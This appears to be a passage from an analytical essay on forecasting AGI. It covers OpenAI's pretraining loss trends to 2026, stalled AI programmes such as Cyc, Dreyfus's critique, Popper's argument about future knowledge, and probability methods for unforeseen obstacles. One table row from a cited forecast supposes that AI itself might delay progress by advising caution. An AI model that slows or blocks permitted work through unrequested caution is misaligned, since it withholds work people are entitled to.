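| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is a geometric average calculated directly from the loss. These differences look small, but OpenAI associates them with models moving from fluent conversation to useful chains of reasoning, and then to solving open mathematical problems. Reinforcement learning also improved over the same years, so the association doesn't prove that lower loss caused each advance.

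According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the post, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the main exception. So the people who thought OpenAI's pretraining had slowed down were right, and the slowdown lasted long enough to count as a stall if the goal had been lower loss. But they were wrong to expect AI progress to slow down with it, since the best score on the Capabilities Index rose from 126 to 155 in the same period.

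Pretraining then recovered. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

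Part of the earlier flatness could be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method split the same file into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95. That increase would hide an improvement larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. It also mentions that the test text is fairly small and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole graph is an artefact.

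The fall in 2026 is harder to explain away, because a second company's model has reached a similar loss on the same test. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, divided into the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819, which is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's and well below GPT-4.5's. Anthropic published its loss curve in December 2026 in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling beforehand while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test texts, so their losses can't be compared directly, but the difference in trend suggests that much of the slowdown was specific to OpenAI.

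### How long the faster rate might last

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI systems that automate research, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. If he is right, the loss could fall even faster.

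gw offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computing power that it had been unable to use before. Such a backlog can only be used up once, so the loss would fall quickly for a while and then return to a slower rate.

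The longer record is compatible with this. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 2026 model at about 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15, or 0.04 to 0.05 a year, which is about twice METR's rate for the earlier period rather than seven times. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the recovery only returned OpenAI's main models to a level it had reached 14 months earlier. Later models went well beyond that level, which a backlog of research could explain but a return to GPT-4.5 can't.

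METR has looked for a matching change in capability, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed one when the loss began to fall faster. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Techkoll quotes Kaplan making a similar point about reinforcement learning. The researchers' hypothesis would explain why capability rose while OpenAI's loss was flat, and why it didn't rise seven times faster afterwards. But the period of faster decline covers less than a year, and Claude Fable 5.2's high score came only at the end of it.

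The loss can't fall at a constant rate forever, because some of the test text is unpredictable. OpenAI doesn't know how much, so nobody can calculate how much further the loss can fall. Near the minimum, a small drop in loss might bring a larger gain in ability than the same drop did earlier, so a slowing loss curve might be a poor sign of a stall.

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. A developer whose model is at 0.76 would reach that range in about five or six months at METR's rate for 2026, or in roughly three years at the previous rate.

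## What the cases have in common and whether anyone could have foreseen them

Two of the six programmes, logic-based AI and Cyc, stalled on their main goal even though researchers found contradictions in both and repaired them. The table compares all six cases. A fault counts as foreseen only if somebody described it before it appeared.

| Case | Trouble | Who found it | Foreseen? | Repaired? | Repair before explanation? | Stalled? |
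|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-based AI, 1986 | Contradiction: a rule for persistence let a gun unload itself | Hanks and McDermott; Lifschitz separately | Not this fault, though critics expected trouble | Yes, within months | No | Yes, mostly for other reasons |
| Cyc, from 1984 | Contradictory assertions; a machine that never learned by itself | Its own team | Lenat expected to fail, but not in this way | Contradictions yes, learning no | No | Yes |
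| Ideal agents, 2013–2015 | Theorems that rule out the goal | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff; Leike and Hutter | No, though one key theorem dated from 1955 | Partly | No | MIRI gave up later projects, for unclear reasons |
| Deeper networks, 2015 | Unexplained failure: more layers, more errors | He's team and two earlier groups | No | Yes, in the same paper | Yes | No |
| Large training runs, 2022–2026 | Unexplained crashes and jumps in the loss | The engineers running them | In general, not in detail | Mostly | Often | No |
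| Pretraining, 2024–2026 | Disappointing gains from larger models | The developers | Partly: scaling laws implied shrinking gains | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's loss barely fell for almost three years, but AI progress continued |

Researchers explained the contradictions before fixing them, but they often fixed the unexplained failures without yet knowing the cause. This almost follows from the definitions, because a proof that a theory contradicts itself usually shows where the conflict lies. An engineer whose training loss is rising has only a symptom, and tries changes until one works.

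The people who found these faults all worked on the programme or on closely related research, and McDermott and Hutter helped find faults in their own theories. Outside critics predicted trouble but didn't find these particular faults.

### Workarounds and rival methods

Six cases are too few to show that contradictions stop programmes and unexplained failures don't, though the table might suggest it. The three programmes that kept going also all trained neural networks in 2015 or later, with far more computing power than the others had. Either kind of trouble may stop a programme only when researchers have no workaround and no rival method.

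The neural-network cases fit this idea, since shortcut connections, restarts from checkpoints and reinforcement learning all let work continue before anyone understood the problem. Logic-based AI doesn't fit, because it had workarounds for the shooting problem within months and still stalled. Rival methods made its position worse because researchers could leave for them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe two schools of early AI. One used logic and studied problem solving. The other, which used statistics and studied learning in simulated neurons, was still available when the first got stuck.

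A workaround helps a research programme that is in trouble, but a rival method can end that programme while helping the wider field. If large pretrained networks met a problem that nobody could work around, research on them would stall, but AGI research as a whole would stall only if no other method was ready to take over. A rival method can exist for a long time before it is ready. Researchers were building neural networks in the 1950s, but these didn't become the main approach to AI until the 2010s.

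No single fault ended a programme, which fits the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of how major theories fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes Lakatos's example of the planet Neptune, which astronomers found where Newton's theory implied it should be. Lakatos thought that if they hadn't found it, they would have kept the theory and blamed the atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet. In his view, a major theory falls only when the research built on it slowly comes to a halt, which describes both logic-based AI and Cyc fairly well.

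Whether researchers could measure progress quickly fits the table at least as well as whether they had workarounds. People who train neural networks can watch an error rate or a loss, so they quickly learn whether a change has helped. Nobody had such a measure for common sense. The Cyc team wrote itself a test in 1985, then changed its plans so that the test no longer applied. We can't separate these explanations using these cases, because the programmes with plenty of money also had workarounds and quick measurements.

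### Failures that leave few records

We also can't use these cases to estimate how often programmes stall. Two of the six did (33%), but each case is in the table because something went wrong, or seemed to, and somebody wrote about it. To estimate the frequency, we would need a list of programmes chosen without regard to how they turned out.

The published record understates both how often research programmes recover and how often they stall. Researchers rarely write about a fault they fixed quickly, and they have little reason to write about a project they quietly dropped.

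Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from chess. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon published a detailed description of a chess program that still had bugs. That was the last detailed report on it. In 1959 a philosopher told a conference that machines could already play a good game. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves, and its developers didn't mention the defeat. When Simon next wrote about chess, he announced another program, which handled only a restricted kind of endgame. Anyone relying on these publications would have counted the first program as a success.

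Dreyfus was hostile to the people he described. In his long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert called Dreyfus's charges against Simon defamatory. But Papert also reported that people had told him not to bother replying, because others really had made false claims about AI.

A project can also end when a laboratory changes its subject. According to Dreyfus, Harvard's Computation Laboratory stopped working on machine translation of Russian and concentrated on English grammar. The laboratory stayed open, so a list of closed laboratories would not include this failure.

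### Popper on future knowledge

A complete record would be of little use if nobody could predict such failures even in principle. Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the belief, which he attributed to Marxists among others, that scientific laws let us predict the course of history. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out his argument, which in short is:

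1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We cannot predict scientifically how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the course of human history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of history can be a basis for predicting it, and historicism fails.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. Popper found it convincing on its own, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. He later published a more formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results.

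An unnamed obstacle is future knowledge in this sense. A forecaster who described the shooting problem in 1980 would have discovered it then, so it would no longer have been unnamed.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's point is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows them now, but this doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. Likewise, students can't answer the questions they can't answer, but they might still get every question right. The article agrees that the future will probably bring surprises because the past brought so many, but this is evidence from experience, not a logical proof.

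The article also mentions people in the early 20th century who predicted television without knowing how to build a television set. A forecaster could similarly be right that a new kind of training failure will appear by 2030, because Popper's argument rules out only describing the failure in advance.

Popper also wrote that his argument was compatible with predicting, as economists do, that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, Sandberg (2021) considers which other forms of prediction are possible and where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal".

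Another part of Popper's case is a bigger problem for forecasters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought we can predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is an isolated system that repeats itself, and human society is not such a system. He also distinguished laws from trends, which can change when the conditions behind them change. Scaling laws are trends in this sense, despite their name. The rate at which research programmes stall would be one too, so a rate from the 1980s is a good guide only if AI research today resembles AI research then. Forecasters can still make an estimate, but they have reason to treat it as very uncertain.

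### Unconceived alternatives

An argument by the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford applies more directly to a list of obstacles. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than the rivals they have considered, but they may not have considered the right one. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) explains that the argument is an induction from the history of science, in which scientists choosing a theory repeatedly failed to think of valid alternatives that later scientists would accept. For example, astronomers who accepted Newton's theory of gravity in 1800 hadn't thought of general relativity, which would also have fitted their observations. Stanford infers that today's fundamental theories probably also have alternatives that no one has thought of.

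An explanation that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with than a choice between known explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* considers a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games might cause the aggression, or both might result from bullying or neglect at home. A researcher can design a study to tell these possibilities apart, but not one to rule out an explanation that hasn't occurred to anyone.

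Someone who finds an answer to every known obstacle and concludes that AGI research won't stall is also reasoning by elimination, and Stanford's argument is a good objection to this. He infers from past cases that unconceived alternatives probably exist, without saying what they are. But that is a claim about likelihood, so people who use his argument to show that an unforeseen obstacle is likely can't also maintain that its likelihood is unknowable.

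Philosophers disagree about how likely unconceived alternatives are. Ruhmkorff (2019), in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, denies that history provides evidence of them in any particular field. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the likelihood depends on how scientific communities are organised and how long a theory has been around. If many independent groups have searched for decades without finding a rival, there is probably less left to find than after one group has searched for a month.

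Others have suggested that science has become less vulnerable to the problem. Stanford disagrees in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, because he thinks professional careers, peer review and very large projects have made unorthodox theorising harder. AGI research gives both sides some support, because more people than ever are looking for flaws, but most of them work on the same kind of network.

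### Faults that someone could have found earlier

Several of the faults in the table followed from things people already knew. The shooting problem needed only four axioms, Löb's theorem was decades old when Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, and the bug that affected GPT-4.5 was in free software that anyone could read. The right check would have revealed each fault earlier, but we can't work out from Popper's argument when people will carry out such checks.

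The loss spikes in PaLM are a better candidate for a failure that researchers couldn't have predicted from the evidence they had, since smaller versions of the model trained without them. But measuring attention scores in the smaller versions might have given some warning.

Hindsight makes it easy to be too confident that someone could have foreseen these problems. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, warn that people tend to believe past events were inevitable and that those involved should have realised this. They recommend judging a prediction only by what people knew at the time. In 1985 a researcher could have tested the new logics in thousands of ways, and had no particular reason to try the shooting example first.

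Repairs can be hard to foresee too. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that hard work and resources can solve, which they call grind, from those that need a new idea, which they call insight. Project managers can often estimate grind quite well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then about 155 years old, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. It was proved in November 2026, with the help of AI. Computing power can now produce some of the ideas that used to depend on people, so the line between grind and insight has moved. Repairs that need a new idea may therefore arrive sooner, although their timing is still hard to predict.

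### Dreyfus's prediction

Hubert Dreyfus is the best counterexample to the claim that nobody can foresee such trouble. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired him to evaluate the AI research led by Newell and Simon. Brey (2001) writes that Dreyfus thought this research had solved certain kinds of problem but was completely on the wrong track in trying to simulate human intelligence. Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in his 1965 report.

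One of the report's two arguments is based on the field's record, in which early successes led to bold claims and then to unexpected difficulties. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Dreyfus found that eight years later no program could play even good amateur chess. Machine translation succeeded earliest and failed most clearly, after five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it.

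The other argument is that these difficulties come from a limit on digital computers. Dreyfus gave the example of betting on a horse race. A program can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, but a horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. The program will never finish if it examines every fact that could matter, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

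A second program could choose the relevant facts, but it would need its own way to recognise what is relevant, and so on without end. Language leads to a similar problem, because each word's meaning depends on the context, and the context depends on the words' meanings. Dreyfus concluded that when programmers try to match everyday human abilities in these areas, "a contradiction develops within the program itself". He thought people avoid this contradiction because they can keep many facts vaguely in mind and leave meanings partly open.

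He didn't predict failure everywhere, which makes his forecast easier to test. He divided intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, memory games | Possible | Correct |
| Simple formal problems | Checkers, reading a typed page | Possible | Correct |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, proofs in harder mathematics | Possible only to a small extent | Wrong: computers beat the best players and prove major theorems |
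| Problems without fixed rules | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | Impossible | Wrong: neural networks do all of these |

Armstrong and colleagues consider Dreyfus's report remarkably prescient, and often right for the right reasons. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that decent chess programs were a long way off, and that computers would have great difficulty with ambiguity and context. He erred by pushing his conclusions to extremes, for example by writing that "the boundary may be near", and he failed to foresee that AI researchers would develop new methods. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues cited computers' success at chess, passable translation and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as evidence against him, and language models have since made his error look much larger.

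Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle get around his limit by simulating the brain, as it could any physical system that processes information. But nobody knew the brain's equations, and he thought that solving even the simplest would take far too long. He hoped instead for non-digital machines that could work with patterns and vague similarities. Neural networks do roughly this on digital computers, without the brain's equations. Papert complained that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. Stanford's argument applies here too, since Dreyfus had ruled out only the solutions he considered.

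The report predicts none of the specific faults in the table. It could hardly have described the shooting problem, because the logics involved appeared 15 years later. Dreyfus was also writing mainly about programs that search through possible moves or steps, not about McCarthy's plan to write common sense as axioms.

But Dreyfus came close to identifying some of the reasons that logic-based AI and Cyc missed their main goals. The allergic horse is the same sort of problem as McCarthy's fence in the river, an obstacle to crossing that nobody would think to list. The endless series of programs for choosing relevant facts resembles Cyc's difficulty in choosing a microtheory, which requires the common sense that Cyc was supposed to supply. He foresaw a particular kind of trouble, which is much more informative than predicting only that something would go wrong.

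This weakens the claim that the two programmes stalled for reasons nobody foresaw. A forecaster in 1984 could have cited Dreyfus and listed the difficulty of telling which facts matter as a possible obstacle. Researchers managed to repair the contradictions that nobody had described in advance. Cyc is the less certain example, because people still disagree about why it never learned by itself.

In 1965, it would have been hard to tell that Dreyfus was worth listening to. Armstrong and colleagues point out that he was an outsider with no expertise in AI who contradicted the experts, and that such people are usually wrong. They compare him with McCarthy, Minsky and two other researchers, who proposed in 1955 that ten people could make a significant advance towards machine intelligence in one summer. That proposal was careful and came from the best experts available, so it should have been more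 reliable than Dreyfus's claims, but it turned out far worse. Dreyfus knew the research well and many of his claims could be tested, but these were weak signs in his favour.

Armstrong and colleagues think computer scientists should at least have allowed that Dreyfus might be right, and watched to see whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued. He correctly predicted more disappointment from the field's record, without needing a theory of what computers can't do. He also expected a permanent barrier because of his argument about the limits of digital computers, but later research overcame it.

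## Putting a probability on an obstacle nobody has named

Dreyfus used AI's record to predict further disappointment without knowing which faults would cause it. Forecasters can put a number on this kind of prediction using several methods that estimate the chance of something nobody has described yet. Each method depends on an assumption that the available data can't test. The worked examples use invented inputs, so their results illustrate the methods and are not forecasts.

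### Allowing for a flawed forecast

Suppose a careful analysis puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 80%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a figure like this is only the probability if the analysis is sound. Let X be the arrival of AGI by 2040, and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

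If an analysis puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 80%, a forecaster might allow an 85% chance that the analysis is sound, and a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 if it isn't. The forecast then falls to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 72.5%. This correction covers unnamed obstacles as well as ordinary mistakes, because either could make the analysis unsound.

To estimate P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide the argument into its theory, model and calculations, and multiply the chances that each is good enough. In an AGI forecast, the theory might be that larger networks keep gaining abilities, and the model might be a curve relating ability to computing power. Invented values of 0.9 for the theory, 0.95 for the model and 0.995 for the calculations give about 0.85. Real error rates are hard to find. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1%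 of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, but that range leaves out the many flawed papers that don't deserve retraction.

The method matters most for extreme probabilities. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe happening if the report is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

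They concede that for middling probabilities the correction could go either way. The fall to 72.5% depends on the guess that AGI has a 30% chance if the analysis is flawed. If the flaw is a missed shortcut to AGI, the right figure might be 95%, and the forecast would rise to 82%. The method's main weakness is that it gives no help in choosing between 30% and 95%.

A second, independent analysis would help, because a flaw in both is less likely than a flaw in one. But AGI forecasts are rarely independent. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

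### Barriers that have not appeared

A forecaster can also learn from progress that continues. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hidden barrier lies somewhere in the next five tenfold increases in computing power, and that it is equally likely to appear at each of them. Each increase then has a 4% chance of revealing it. If two increases pass without a barrier, 8 of the original 100 percentage points drop out. Of the remaining 92, 12 belong to a barrier that is still ahead and 80 to there being none:

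0.12 / (0.12 + 0.80) = 0.13.

The chance of a barrier has fallen from 20% to about 13%, but the chance that the next increase will reveal it has risen slightly, from 4% to 4.3%. A run of successes is therefore a reason to worry less about meeting a barrier at all, but not about meeting one at the next increase.

This kind of evidence accumulates quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, two tenfold increases take just under three years.

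The method's weak point is that it spreads the probability evenly. Someone who thinks the hardest problems come last might put the whole 20% on the final two increases, and would learn nothing from passing the first two. The method also assumes that people recognise a barrier when they reach it. In 2025, OpenAI's nearly flat pretraining loss would have looked like one. Finally, five increases may not be enough to reach AGI. If the goal moves further away, as Lenat's did, the forecaster has to add more increases, any of which could run into a barrier.

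### Failures seen only once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed another method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Ecologists now use it to estimate how much a survey of species has missed.

Suppose engineers have recorded 40 failures in large training runs, and 12 were of types that occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 12/40, so the next failure has about a 30% chance of being of a new type. This is the share of recorded failures that would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 39, since each of the 12 has no match among the rest.

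A laboratory could apply this to its own logs without any theory of what causes failures. But the estimate depends on how the engineers classify those failures. If they reclassified six of the 12 one-off failures as types they had seen several times, the estimate would drop to 15%. It isn't obvious, for example, whether the bug that affected GPT-4.5 was a new type of failure or just another software bug.

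The method also assumes that future failures come from the same mixture as past ones, which may not be true for larger runs. Some faults, like the rounding error in long 16-bit sums, never appear in small runs, so recording more small runs would not reveal them.

New types of failure rarely stall research. If the next failure has a 30% chance of being a new type, and one in 500 new types stops research for years, the chance that the next failure is a new type that does so is 0.30/500, or 0.06%. The method provides only the 30%, so the one in 500 has to be estimated another way.

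### Base rates from earlier programmes

The most direct approach is to ask how often research programmes have stalled in the past. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a related method for estimating when AGI will arrive, which he called semi-informative priors. It treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails to. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/m, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is

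1/(m + n).

The "semi-informative" part is the choice of m, which comes from rough comparisons with other ambitious research goals rather than detailed knowledge of AI.

The same formula can estimate the chance of an unforeseen stall. Suppose that past programmes suggest a 1 in 50 chance in the first year, and that deep learning has gone 14 years without a stall, counting from its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. The chance for the next year is then 1/64. The chance of getting through ten more years is

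63/64 × 64/65 × … × 72/73 = 63/73,

because everything in between cancels. That is 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of a stall within ten years. The result changes a great deal with the starting rate:

| Invented chance in the first year | Chance next year, after 14 years without a stall | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 34 | 23% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 64 | 14% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 214 | 4% |

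Without an unbiased list of past programmes, a forecaster has little basis for choosing among these rows. The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial were a year of one researcher's work, or a fixed amount of computing power, most of the trials would fall in the last few years, and getting through those years without a stall would be much stronger evidence against a future one.

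### Ten steps to less than 1%

Most published forecasts consider only named obstacles. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is an extreme example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered it in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. A brilliant system that cost more than that wouldn't count. They listed ten things that all have to happen, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

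| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for each human it replaces | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
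| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The lowest, 16%, comes from comparing computers with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. AGI might need far less computing power than a brain if better software closed the gap, and they allowed for that, but also for it needing far more.

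They also consider what forecasters can't foresee, comparing technological progress to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block some of the paths. Even if every known path is blocked, there may be another way through, and a path that looks clear may be blocked further on. They therefore advise against extreme confidence without a strong reason, such as a law of physics.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an online discussion of the paper, Sanders answered the objection that a forecast of 0.4% looks extremely confident by saying that their uncertainty about each step makes the product of the probabilities small. His arithmetic is right, since the chance of ten heads in a row is about one in a thousand even though nobody is confident about any single toss. Unlike coin tosses, though, the steps towards AGI are not independent.

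### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky called this way of arriving at low probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, he wrote that he had never reasoned this way and advised others not to. The standard example, described in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more at 50% each would imply a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%, and he won the nomination.

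Multiplying probabilities gives the correct chance that several things all happen, provided that each probability assumes the earlier things have happened. Yudkowsky's main complaint, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is that people don't really make this assumption. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so the estimates for his remaining stages should rise.

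A shared cause can greatly change the chance that several steps all succeed. Suppose five steps each have a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. Now suppose they all depend on how hard AI research is, but are otherwise independent. There is a 50% chance that research is easy, in which case each step has a 90% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%.

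Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this danger. For instance, they gave a large expansion of chip production much better odds in a world close to AGI than in the world as it was. Their critic in the online discussion still thought the forecast was "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it required too many things to go right separately. He compared it to asking whether the sum of five random numbers will be above its average, and answering 1 in 32 because each number would have to be above its own average. The correct answer for bell-shaped distributions is one half, because a high number can make up for a low one.

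Very efficient software can make up for expensive chips in the same way. The critic later accepted that the 16% factor already allows for this, but then asked what the first two factors were supposed to measure. The question is reasonable, since algorithms good enough to make AGI cheap would also have passed the first step.

### Surprises that speed research up

The forecast has five factors for events that could derail progress and none for events that could speed it up. People who expect surprises to help as often as they hurt consider this its most serious fault. One critic added three events that could speed up progress: an international race to build AGI, breakthroughs made by an early and expensive AGI, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each has a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043, the forecast's total rises from 0.4% to about 14%.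 Even at 1% each, the total would be about 3%. One of the two forecasters replied that it was very reasonable to give these scenarios some probability.

The 5% figures are as much a guess as anything in the original, but they show that a very low estimate depends mostly on what the forecaster left out. The formula from Ord and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ten-step argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 if it is. The total probability is then 0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 2.4%, about six times the original estimate. Adding an eleventh factor of 90% for unnamed obstacles would only lower the original estimate from 0.4% to 0.36%, so a forecast this low is far more sensitive to unforeseen help than to unforeseen obstacles.

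With 17 years left, the forecast could still turn out to be right, but the first two factors now look too low. In 2026 AI systems prove major theorems and complete programming projects that would once have taken a team months. But the last seven factors multiply to only 10%, so someone who accepts those would still put transformative AGI by 2043 at 10%, even if they now set the first three to 100%.

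Much of the remaining pessimism comes from the definition. AI that does most intellectual work doesn't need robots and may not need a massive expansion of chip production. Dropping those two factors and treating the first three steps as certain gives a product of 38%.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Some people refuse to estimate such probabilities. They argue that a figure like 13% looks like a measurement but is based only on guesses. They also think there are too many possible theories of how minds work for anyone to spread probability over them sensibly, and that it would be better to work on the technical problems.

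The RAND report gives them some support. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can check forecasts of AGI until it arrives, and that skill at short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 AI predictions in which the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

These are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but refusing to give one doesn't remove the need to decide. A company that spends billions on a data centre is betting that progress won't stop soon, whether or not anyone writes down the odds. The calculations also show which assumptions matter. In the base-rate example, changing the starting rate moved the ten-year chance from 4% to 23%, so it is worth looking for better data on past programmes. People who refuse all numbers can't consistently claim that AGI is very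 unlikely to arrive soon, because that is a rough probability too.

Sarma and colleagues prefer to treat forecasts as scenarios. They recommend preparing for a range of AI futures, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also recommend agreeing on triggers for reviewing assumptions. For example, planners would reconsider the scenarios in which AGI takes a long time if AI could complete multi-week software projects by itself or automated more than half of AI research. The report advises against responding automatically to a trigger, because AI has already passed many thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and the right response depends on the circumstances.

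Both of these triggers are signs of faster progress. The report describes another AI winter as plausible without developing that scenario, but it includes some evidence that could serve as a trigger for one. If training runs costing $10 billion or more kept lowering the loss but the models did no better on unfamiliar problems, this would suggest that current designs are inadequate, even if nobody knew why. Like Vinge's list of symptoms, such a trigger can reveal an obstacle before anyone has named it.

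Bengio and colleagues also use scenarios, which they developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In these scenarios, AI progress by 2030 has stalled, slowed, continued at its recent pace or accelerated. They consider all four plausible and give no probabilities. They compare a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

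In this scenario, progress stalls for familiar reasons, such as diminishing returns, lack of computing power and falling investment. But the report also says researchers can't reliably predict where diminishing returns will set in. The stall comes soon after 2025 in the scenario, but progress did not stop in 2026, so this version now looks unlikely, though a later stall remains possible.

### The recent record of forecasters

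In recent years, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The dates probably moved this far because AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a personal newsletter, cites a review of benchmark results from 2022 to 2025 which found that both AI experts and skilled general forecasters had predicted too little progress.

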